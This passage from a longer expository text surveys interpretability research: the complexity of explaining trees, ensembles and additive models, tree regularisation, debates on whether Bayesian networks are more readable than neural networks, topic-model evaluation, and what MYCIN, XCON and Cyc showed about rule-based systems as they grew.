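Barceló and colleagues considered only single decisions, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also considers whole models. It defines a set of features as globally sufficient if their values determine the model's output for every input. In the bank's tree, the smallest such set is income and debt.

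For trees, the smallest globally sufficient set can be found in polynomial time, although finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision is NP-complete. A single decision can have exponentially many irreducible reasons, but a model has only one irreducible globally sufficient set, which contains every feature that can change a decision. Finding the smallest global set is also easier than finding the smallest reason for networks, though no known method is fast. For perceptrons, finding the global set is harder. A feature with a small weight matters only if some combination of the other features brings the total close to the threshold, and such a combination can be very hard to find.

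A reader can know which features matter and still be unable to predict the output. For parity, the globally sufficient set contains all the bits, but knowing this doesn't help the reader determine whether a given input has odd or even parity.

Combining several models can remove the advantage of trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that vote, such as random forests. The three questions are hard to answer for a forest even if every tree in it is tiny. Limiting the number of trees helps more with two of them, because a computer can then check every combination of one ending from each tree. Three trees with 100 endings each have a million combinations, but ten such trees have 10²⁰. The third question, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree. For linear models, a vote between just two can make it hard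 to find the smallest change.

They therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations are a priority. This suits explanations computed by a program, but people who read the trees themselves may well prefer shallow ones.

Models that add up one curve per feature, like the one that showed the asthma pattern, also vary in how hard they are for a computer to explain. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that a computer can quickly find the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason if every feature has a short, fixed list of possible values. If features can take any value in a range, the search is still quick for smooth curves made from simple polynomials. It becomes hard when each curve is itself a neural network or a collection of boosted trees, because the computer has to find the curve's highest and lowest points.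 A person can often see these at a glance on a plotted curve, so the worst case may have little bearing on the charts that doctors read.

### Training networks that small trees can imitate

Since an exact tree can be too large to use, some researchers settle for an approximate one. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. But nothing in ordinary training makes a network easy for a small tree to imitate. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, therefore changed the training of the network itself:

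1. Fit a decision tree to the network's current outputs.
2. Count how many questions the tree asks about an average input.
3. Multiply this number by a chosen strength, add it to the network's error, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

To adjust the weights, the training algorithm has to calculate how a slight change in them would affect the number of questions. Fitting a tree doesn't provide a way to do this, so Wu and colleagues trained a small helper network to estimate the number of questions from the main network's weights. A pass through the training data took almost twice as long when it included training the helper. They trained the helper only once every 25 passes, so the average pass took about 4% longer.

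The method was tested on data from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, data from 53,236 patients with HIV, and recordings of speech. On the sepsis and speech data, when each input passed through 20 to 30 questions in the imitating tree, networks trained with the method had an AUC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than networks trained with standard penalties. Trees trained directly on the data did not match this combination of accuracy and short paths, though 20 to 30 questions is still a lot to work through by hand.

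A sepsis specialist found some of the trees useful. The tree that predicted mechanical ventilation made sense because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree that predicted death in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some patients with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. As with the asthma rule, an expert found a suspicious pattern by reading a model. But this model was a tree built to imitate a network, and the network might not have the same pattern.

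The trees agreed with the networks on 81% of test cases for death in hospital, 90% for mechanical ventilation and 93% for the onset of AIDS. Someone who used the tree for death in hospital to predict the network's output would therefore be wrong in nearly one case in five. Agreement can also be high when one output is much more common than the other, even if the tree reveals little about how the network decides. If a network predicts survival for 80% of patients, a rule that always predicts survival agrees with it 80% of the time.

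Wu and colleagues want the network to do better than a small tree on difficult cases, so they do not aim for perfect agreement between the two. The tree is therefore least reliable as a guide to the network in those cases. They also concede that a small, faithful tree may not exist for some problems. For these, they propose fitting separate trees to groups that experts already distinguish, such as patients in surgical and cardiac intensive care.

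### Operating a model from memory

In the essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett discusses this training method, known as tree regularisation, and proposes a stricter test than whether a person can follow a model's steps. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, loses all access to it, and then has to run it with a pen and blank paper, with no time limit. Barnett thinks Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose moves by exploring possible continuations, would pass. A large image-recognition network would fail because nobody could remember its weights.

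Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a large decision tree would also fail Barnett's definition, because he wouldn't remember all its questions and how they fit together. He could build a new tree from the data, but he could also build a new network. He considers large trees and neural networks both uninterpretable, and objects to combining Barnett's definition with the belief that decision trees are interpretable.

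Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones and pointed out that tree regularisation penalises size. Shah replied that a complex task such as image recognition would produce large trees even with the penalty. He also asked why anyone with an interpretable tree would still need the network. Barnett accepted that tree regularisation does not combine a network's performance with an explanation people can understand, but hoped that some other penalty would. Another commenter asked what to do if something goes wrong in the 10% to 15% of cases where the tree and the network disagree, and Barnett had no good answer.

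The experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues supports Shah, since people forgot much of what they had learned from trees only two or three questions deep. But a model's size doesn't determine whether someone can operate it from memory. A person could reproduce every output of the million-ending parity tree or the 20-unit network by remembering a short rule based on counting ones, though they would first have to discover that rule by studying the model.

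## A causal network with its labels removed

A Bayesian network can look easier to read than a neural network, even one of similar size, because every variable in it has a name. In a well-known example by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered such networks, arrows run from the season to rain and to a garden sprinkler, from rain and the sprinkler to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. Most people can follow this at once because it matches what they already know about weather and gardens.

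### One inference

A smaller version, without the season and the slipperiness, is enough to show how such a network works. It rains with probability 0.2, the sprinkler is independently on with probability 0.3, and the pavement is wet if either happens.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | wet |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | wet |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | wet |
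| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | dry |

Someone who sees a wet pavement can cross out the last row. The three wet rows that remain have a total probability of 0.44. Rain accounts for 0.2 of that, so its probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.45. If a neighbour then mentions that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows are left. Rain accounts for 0.06 of their 0.30, so its probability returns to 0.2. Researchers call this explaining away. The sprinkler is enough to account for the water, so the wet pavement is no longer evidence of rain.

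If the neighbour hoses down the pavement instead, it will be wet whatever the weather, so the probability of rain stays at 0.2 when the network is used as a causal model.

### Random strings instead of names

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the names create much of this impression of understanding. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he points out that the calculation doesn't depend on them. The same code could model sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of rain and the sprinkler, sleep quality in place of the wet pavement, and the next day's productivity in place of slipperiness. If somebody replaced every name with a random string, the model would give the same outputs but look much harder to interpret.

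Wentworth grants the objection that it is unfair to fault causal models for not connecting names to objects, since they don't try to, but he holds that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal variables to things outside it. When researchers find a unit in a neural network that reliably responds to trees, they count this as a success because they know what the unit stands for. The equivalent task for a causal model would be to cover up the names and work out what each variable stands for. Wentworth thinks people are no better at this for causal models than for neural networks. Labeling a variable "tree" doesn't help anyone check that it tracks trees. People looking at a neural network's unnamed units can at least see how little they know.

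If rain in the sprinkler network is renamed X7, the sprinkler Q2 and the wet pavement K9, a reader can still calculate 0.45 and 0.2, just as Slack's participants could run trees whose inputs were only "a", "b" and "c". The reader can also predict that, whatever the two starting probabilities are, learning that K9 and Q2 both occurred leaves the probability of X7 at its starting value. So the network is still traceable and simulatable, and the reader keeps some predictive understanding. But they lose grounding, and with it any way to judge whether 0.45 is a sensible answer.

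That loss can be serious. If the asthma rule had read "X31 lowers the risk of dying", the doctors would have had no reason to object.

### Designed models and learned models

One commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that engineers who build a model by hand choose each variable to represent a concept and decide how measurements feed into it. "Season" may come from a calendar, for example, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Wentworth answered that large hand-written programs have the same problem as neural networks, because their variables drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. The zeros that stood for normal heart rates in the pneumonia data are a similar case.

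Wentworth conceded, though, that the problem is much worse in a learned system than in a hand-built one of the same size. The commenter thought this contradicted the essay's title. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison needs models that can do the same task. People can't write a causal model by hand that does what large neural networks do, so a probabilistic model with those abilities would also have to learn its structure from data.

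The objection holds for hand-built models, whose makers usually know what each variable should mean and can check it. But this isn't an advantage of causal models as such, because people can also build small neural networks by hand and name the units. For example, in the network that detects exactly one of two warning signs, unit P counts the signs and unit Q is on only when both are present.

It also matters whether a variable is measured or inferred. Anyone can compare the variable "rain" with a rain gauge. The inputs of a neural network often have names that people can check in the same way, such as "age" or "blood pressure". The variables between the inputs and the output lack names, so comparing a measured variable in a causal model with a hidden unit in a neural network is misleading.

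### The number of parameters

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with much of it but found its title too strong. Byrnes argued that if a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the network is obviously less interpretable, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either model. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

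The sprinkler network shows where such savings come from. The rule "wet if either occurs" takes no numbers. With twenty possible causes and the rule "wet if any occurs", the whole network would need only 20 numbers, one probability for each cause. Without a rule, the table for wetness would have about a million rows. To replace the table with the rule, someone has to know how pavements get wet.

Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, with two exceptions. The first is when people understand a process well enough to restrict the model heavily, as in some physics experiments. The second is when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. Rudin gives the same explanation for why short rule lists succeed. Byrnes's reply therefore holds for many models in use today, but it doesn't show that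 a probabilistic model would stay small if it had to do everything a large neural network does.

### Known rules of inference

A Bayesian network also limits what a system can do with its numbers. The system combines them with a known inference algorithm, whereas the layers of a neural network can learn to compute almost anything. One commenter imagines researchers discovering that a neural network runs a known inference algorithm on a huge Bayesian network inside it. This would be great progress, even if nobody could say what the variables in that Bayesian network stood for. People who use a Bayesian network directly know from the start that their system works this way.

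Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted it in part. He added that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm has basically the same structure as a neural network. In both, each part depends directly on only some of the others.

The argument is stronger than this partial acceptance suggests, because a reader can often draw conclusions from the arrows alone. In Pearl's network, every route from season to slipperiness goes through the wet pavement, so once a reader knows whether the pavement is wet, learning the season does not change the probability that it is slippery. This holds for any numbers in the tables and any names on the variables, so the reader can use it to make predictions about inputs that nobody has examined. The connections in a typical neural network support few such predictions, because every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. But the advantage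 shrinks as a Bayesian network gains arrows, and a network with an arrow between every pair of variables allows no such conclusions.

### Knowing when a model will fail

Alex Khripin, another commenter, thinks interpretability matters because people need to understand why a model might be wrong, before or after it makes a mistake. Suppose somebody writes a tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Khripin calls this detector interpretable but not robust, while Wentworth calls it uninterpretable because people who take it for a tree detector are mistaken.

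They disagree partly because Khripin means predictive understanding and Wentworth means grounding. The detector has an accurate label, "green pixels", which lets a reader predict the failures that the label "tree" would hide. So the example supports Wentworth's warning about names, but it also shows why a readable rule is useful, since the reader can find the better label in the rule.

Khripin also describes training a small neural network to approximate a physical system. With a linear model, or one of several simple curved ones, it was trivial to guarantee that the output would change smoothly, and always in the same direction, in regions without data. Guaranteeing the same behaviour in a sufficiently complex network took considerable effort. This is one person's account of one project, but predictive understanding is about inputs in such regions, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the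 variables' names.

### Learning programs from familiar parts

Some researchers hope that a model learned from data can still have parts that people recognise. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who works on probabilistic programming, distinguishes a model's structure from the names of its variables. In probabilistic programming, a model is a program that makes random choices, and a learning algorithm can search for programs that fit the data. Designers can restrict the search to programs made of meaningful pieces. Tan's examples are a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that learned programs for drawing handwritten characters, and a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues for data that change over time. A person can read a program learned by the second system and check whether it contains a cycle, a steady trend or a sudden change.

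Names could be added later. Tan notes that researchers have begun to use language models to make sense of deliberately obscured code, and expects that the same methods would work on learned programs. Tan also argues that size alone doesn't make a program unreadable. The Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator are too complex for any one person to understand completely, but Tan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural networks.

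Byrnes accepts that small learned programs can have a readable structure but doubts that a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated, would still have one. *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) makes a similar argument about facts that people write in by hand, since even "tires are usually black" has many exceptions.

Making a system more readable may also make it perform worse. In *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, an online discussion, one objector argues that a slight push towards readable structure leaves a system almost as messy as before, while a strong push severely impairs it. One form of readable structure is sparsity, in which most of a network's connections have a weight of zero. The objector says that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, but still thinks a careful compromise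 might work.

Tan's reply succeeds for problems where people know the right pieces in advance, such as pen strokes or seasonal cycles, but it helps less where nobody knows them. People also designed the three large programs Tan lists, so these examples support the case for designed models better than for learned ones.

### Topics without names

Some learned probabilistic models put readers in the position Wentworth describes, because their latent variables have no names. A latent variable does not appear in the data, so the model infers it. Topic models, which people use to explore large collections of text, contain dozens or hundreds of latent variables.

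A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. In a model of *New York Times* articles, the most probable words in one topic include "computer", "technology" and "internet", and those in another include "film", "movie" and "theater". Suppose an article is 70% the computer topic and 30% the film topic, and "film" has probability 0.001 in the computer topic and 0.02 in the film topic. Each word in the article then has probability 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067 of being "film".

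The learning algorithm's only input is which words occur in which documents, and it returns numbered topics. People then name each topic after reading its most probable words. Researchers had long assumed that topics were meaningful, and they often printed a few good examples in their papers. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) was the first paper to test this assumption with experiments on people.

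Their main test, word intrusion, works as follows:

1. Choose a topic and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. This way, people can't spot it just because it is rare.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one doesn't belong.

Most people would pick "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platympus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, and one guess in six will be right. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. A topic with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" scored highly. In another, with "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people picked "taxis", although it belonged to the topic.

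The researchers tested three kinds of topic model on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia:

- **pLSI** fits a separate mixture of topics to each document, without assuming anything about which mixtures are likely.
- **LDA** assumes that the mixtures follow a common pattern in which the shares of different topics are nearly independent.
- **CTM** lets topics be correlated, so that an article about one topic can be more likely to include another.

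Each model learned 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight people recruited online did each task. The researchers first removed the names of people and places from the texts, because early participants had needed too much general knowledge to do the task.

### Better fit without clearer topics

Chang and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the words in held-out documents, a fifth of each collection. For one measure, they ranked the whole vocabulary from most to least probable for a document, then averaged the ranks of the words that occur in it, so a lower score is better. The vocabulary had 8,269 words for the newspaper and 15,273 for Wikipedia.

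| Average rank of the words that occurred | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 topics | 784 | 789 | 796 |
| *New York Times*, 100 topics | 778 | 762 | 785 |
| *New York Times*, 150 topics | 777 | 756 | 770 |
| Wikipedia, 50 topics | 962 | 937 | 976 |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | 936 | 880 | 952 |
| Wikipedia, 150 topics | 930 | 852 | 945 |

CTM had the best rank in five of the six comparisons, and every model improved with more topics. On word intrusion, LDA did best in most cases and CTM did worst. People tended to find fewer intruders in the models that gave held-out words a higher probability. Chang and colleagues suggest that as topics become more specific, they become less useful to people.

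A second test measured whether people agreed with the model about individual documents. Participants saw a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, and had to pick the topic that didn't belong. Three were the model's main topics for the document, and the fourth was one it had given a low share. CTM generally did worst again. People agreed with the models about articles on one narrow subject, such as the dance Lindy Hop, but much less about the Wikipedia article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

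These results support the conclusion that researchers can't use a model's fit as evidence that its latent variables mean something to people. They don't prove that a better fit makes topics less meaningful, because the experiment covered only three kinds of model and the differences in fit were small. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, CTM gave held-out words a probability only about 4% higher than LDA did. The test may also have understated how meaningful CTM's topics were. Chang and colleagues note that the intruder could come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot even if both topics were meaningful.

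Even a perfect score on word intrusion would not establish grounding. It would show that people can see what a topic's top five words have in common, but a topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. A topic named "film" because of its top words might also have a large share in articles about sport, where "play" and "star" are common. The test with whole documents comes closer to checking grounding because it compares the topic with something outside the model.

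### How researchers evaluate topics now

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers developed scores that computers can calculate. In *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014) automated word intrusion and compared it with measures of coherence, meaning how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large collection of text. A common coherence score divides the probability of two words occurring together by the probability expected if they were unrelated, takes the logarithm, and scales the result so that 1 is the maximum and 0 means no relation. If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.5%, they appear together 50 times as often as expected by chance, and the score is about 0.74.

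Coherence became the standard measure, and neural topic models scored better on it than older ones. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) pointed out that nobody had checked the measure against human judgement for these newer models. The team, which included Boyd-Graber, compared one older model with two neural ones, using word intrusion and direct ratings by people. The automatic scores favoured one model where the human results showed no clear winner. Doshi-Velez and Kim had warned of this danger.

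Other researchers questioned whether tests like word intrusion resemble what users do. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, asked people to write their own labels for topics, as researchers do when they apply topic models. They found that the usual coherence scores may not identify the most suitable model or the best number of topics for some specialised collections.

Language models can now replace the human participants. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate topics and look for intruders. Its answers agreed with human judgements better than the coherence scores did. This makes it cheaper to find out whether a topic has an obvious name, but not whether the topic tracks what the name refers to. The same question arises when researchers label parts of a neural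 network.

### The cost of calculating a probability

Even if every variable had an accurate name, two difficulties would remain. One is that the probabilities can take too much computation to calculate. The table for the sprinkler network has four rows, but with fifty independent causes it would have about 10¹⁵ rows. Good algorithms avoid writing out the table when the arrows form a simple pattern, such as a chain, but no known algorithm is fast for every network.

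The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof builds a logic puzzle into a network. For example, fifty variables can represent fair coin flips, while other variables compute whether the flips satisfy a long list of conditions. The last variable has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when some combination of flips satisfies every condition. A program that could quickly calculate this probability for any such network could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

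Topic models have this problem in practice. Calculating exactly which mixtures of topics are probable for a document is intractable in LDA, so Chang and colleagues used an approximation. This weakens the argument from known rules of inference, because the system's answer can differ from the correct one, which the tables and the rules of probability determine. To predict the system's outputs, a reader would also have to know how the approximation goes wrong.

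### Which way the arrows point

The other difficulty is that data may not determine the direction of an arrow, as with income and debt in the bank's records. Suppose a network includes only rain and the wet pavement from the sprinkler example. If the arrow runs from rain to wetness, the network gives rain a probability of 0.2, and wet pavement a probability of 1 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't. If the arrow is reversed, the network gives wet pavement a probability of 0.44, and rain a probability of about 0.45 if the pavement is wet and 0 if it is dry. Each combination of rain and wetness has the same probability in both networks, so no number of observations could favour one over the other. But when the neighbour hoses down the pavement, the probability of rain in the reversed network rises from 0.2 to about 0.45, even though hosing the pavement doesn't cause rain.

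Adding the sprinkler lets the data rule out a network whose arrows run from rain to wetness and from wetness to the sprinkler. In that network, the sprinkler would provide no further information about rain once the wetness was known. But when the pavement is known to be wet, learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the probability of rain from 0.45 to 0.2, even though rain and the sprinkler are independent when nothing is known about the pavement.

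In 1990, Thomas Verma and Pearl worked out the general rule that two networks can fit exactly the same data if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not directly connected to each other. In Pearl's full network, the wet pavement is a collider, which fixes the direction of the arrows from rain and the sprinkler to the pavement. The direction of the arrow from wetness to slipperiness is also fixed, because reversing it would create new colliders. These conclusions assume, among other things, that no unmeasured variable affects several of the others.

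The two arrows from the season are not fixed. Three versions fit the data equally well:

- The season affects both rain and the sprinkler.
- Rain affects the season, which affects the sprinkler.
- The sprinkler affects the season, which affects rain.

Someone who can read the names will reject the last two immediately, because neither rain nor a sprinkler can change the season. If the names were random strings, they would need an experiment to rule them out. The names play no part in the calculation, but they can help people choose the right model when the data isn't enough to identify it.

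That works only if the names are accurate. Suppose the values for "season" come from the sprinkler's controller, which switches between a "wet season" and a "dry season" setting according to recent rainfall. Rain then does affect "season", and the reader has rejected the correct network because of a misleading name.

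## Expert systems, Cyc and readable models of the whole world

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, usually through hand-written if-then rules. The people who write the rules also name the variables, which avoids Wentworth's problem of a causal model with its labels removed. Universities and companies built many expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and some of the people who worked on them recorded what happened as the number of rules grew.

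### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria were likely to be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind a case of meningitis. It collected the rules whose conclusions were about the organism and turned their conditions into new goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the doctor for it.

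Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to use. Typing WHY again moved one rule closer to the original goal. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Three WHYs produce three rules, here paraphrased:

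1. A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed.
2. A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids.
3. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, and there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, it may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria.

A doctor could also use the HOW command to ask how MYCIN had concluded, for example, that the patient had not received steroids, and MYCIN would name the rule that had led to this conclusion. These answers were accurate because MYCIN took them from the rules it was running, so it was fully traceable.

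### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little the answers to WHY could help a student. One rule reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this reason. Clancey, who had written an essay about the rule in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but still didn't understand why the rule was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, which leaves out that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

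People can predict what the tetracycline rule does to a six-year-old's prescription without knowing the reason for the rule, but they need the reason to see when the rule is wrong. Clancey notes that a doctor may have to prescribe the drug and accept the blackened teeth if the infection might kill the child. Similarly, MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed a fungal meningitis from California's San Joaquin Valley when it appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not visited the valley. People worked out that unusual winds had carried the organism.

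Doctors often couldn't explain rules that they believed and followed, or they explained them slowly and tentatively. The steps between a rule's conditions and its conclusion are the same for nearly every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

People can add reasons for the rules afterwards, up to a point. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacteria was that alcoholics can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat and have weaker defences. But such explanations have no natural stopping point. A fuller explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, and how much of that is useful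 depends on the reader.

### A strategy hidden in the order

MYCIN's rule about alcoholism has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Their order wouldn't matter in logic, but it mattered in MYCIN because the program checked them one at a time. Putting age before alcoholism kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The earlier conditions made it establish that the patient had meningitis, and then that the meningitis was bacterial, before it considered particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific like this is a sensible way to diagnose, but the strategy isn't written in any of the rules. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing a diagram of how the rules depended on each other.

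Other parts of the order were accidental, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended only on when somebody had entered it. MYCIN checked for alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student who noticed the order of the questions could not tell from the answers to WHY whether that order reflected medical judgement or only the order in which the rules were entered.

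The meanings of names also drifted. One variable, "significance", came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. MYCIN's advice did not suffer, but the rules that used the variable became harder to understand and change. The label had lost some of its grounding, even though MYCIN's developers had chosen every label themselves. In 1983 Clancey thought a more principled design could prevent this drift, but by 1993 he considered it inherent in how such systems change.

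Clancey and colleagues rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stores the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. To untangle the old rules, they needed many hours with the people who had written them. Clancey later concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on the practices of the community that uses it as well as on its notation.

### XCON and the effect of one more rule

XCON, originally named R1, was a much larger system in daily commercial use. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the components of their computers, so most orders were unique, and a typical VAX-11 had about 90 components. XCON checked that each order was complete, added missing parts and drew diagrams of where everything went. Three earlier attempts using ordinary programming had failed. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes the failures partly to how hard it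 was to understand how the parts of those programs interacted, a problem that rules were supposed to solve.

The computer scientist John McDermott built the first version at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that the system had about 250 rules in April 1979 and about 850 by December 1980. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside Digital, gives 2,500 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) gives 6,200. *Configuring the Computer System*, course notes from the University of Auckland, gives 10,129 for September 1988, citing a paper by Digital's staff.

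XCON kept in memory a description of the partly configured computer. On each cycle it found every rule whose conditions matched that description, applied one of them and updated the description. If one matching rule was a special case of another, XCON applied the more specific one. Adding a rule could therefore stop XCON from applying an old one that nobody had edited, and the new rule's changes to the description could affect which rules matched next. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each.

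The Auckland notes translate one complete rule into English. The rule puts a certain type of disk drive into a cabinet and has 14 conditions. Some are about the drive itself, and others check that different rules have already been applied. One of these requires that no cabinet of another type has an unused disk space. Anyone can read this condition. But if a colleague added a rule that deliberately left one of those spaces empty, the older rule would stop applying to such orders, even though its text hadn't changed. The colleague would have to know that the older rule existed to foresee this.

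At first, adding rules was easy. McDermott reports that two major new abilities, one for incomplete orders and one for customers' special requirements, needed almost no changes to the existing rules. Knowing what the system still lacked was harder. In a formal test on 50 orders in 1979, XCON made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at Digital expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long. From May to December 1980, staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes, two of which were wrong rules and missing rules, so faults in the rules affected roughly 16% of orders.

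McDermott also found that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to leave a "convoluted" set of rules that maintainers find harder to understand. The team rewrote XCON in 1980 and reduced it from 750 rules to 500, although the new version could do more. About 150 of the old rules disappeared because they were redundant, needlessly specific or unnecessarily complicated. McDermott expected XCON to need further rewrites.

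Later accounts describe more trouble with maintenance. Bobrow and colleagues report that fixing a fault could mean redesigning a whole set of rules because of interactions with earlier ones. Soloway and colleagues write that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week, and that XCON was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance problem a "nightmare" and say that large rule systems are hard to understand and modify because the purpose of each rule is usually not well specified. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, report that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital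 divided the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise.

Yen and Wright were promoting alternatives to rules like XCON's, so they had a reason to stress its faults. Many rules also changed because Digital's products did, and any other kind of model would have needed updating too. XCON did its job well. By 1986 it was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and according to the Auckland notes, Digital put the savings at about $40 million a year. Its maintainers could read any rule and see what it did on its own, but as the system grew, they found it harder to predict how changing a rule would affect the next order.

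### Cyc

Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write down general knowledge by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, hoping that a program with enough common sense could eventually learn the rest by reading. The staff wrote facts and rules in a formal language based on logic, and a trained person can read each one. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), written as an obituary for the project, estimates that over forty years it took about 2,000 person-years of work, cost about $200 million and produced about 30 million rules. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about nine and a half years without a break.

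Even someone who had read them all would have trouble predicting Cyc's answers. The staff gave up on making the whole collection consistent and divided it into contexts, so that Dracula can be a vampire in one context while vampires don't exist in another. A reader would have to know which context applied and which of the many relevant rules Cyc would use. General logical deduction was too slow for such a large collection, so Cyc came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus described these modules in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

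Lenat died in 2023. His company, Cycorp, had sold applications of Cyc to businesses and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to learn the rest for itself. Language models, which learn from text without anyone coding the facts by hand, overtook it as a source of general knowledge. Cyc can still show the chain of rules behind an answer, as MYCIN could.

### The dispute over inscrutable matrices

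The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has often complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning the tables of weights inside neural networks. Many people conclude that researchers should build AI from something easier to read. But in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that a much more readable alternative probably doesn't exist.

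Every generally intelligent system so far, whether animal or machine, has consisted of a huge number of simple connected units. Among systems of that kind, 1a3orn considers matrices the easiest to study, because a researcher can copy every number exactly and rerun any calculation. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and in a physical network just measuring the strength of a connection could be a major undertaking.

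The other part is about the subject matter. A language model learns to predict text about everything people discuss, so its internal variables have to represent much of the world. 1a3orn is therefore highly confident that any model that predicted text equally well would also be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

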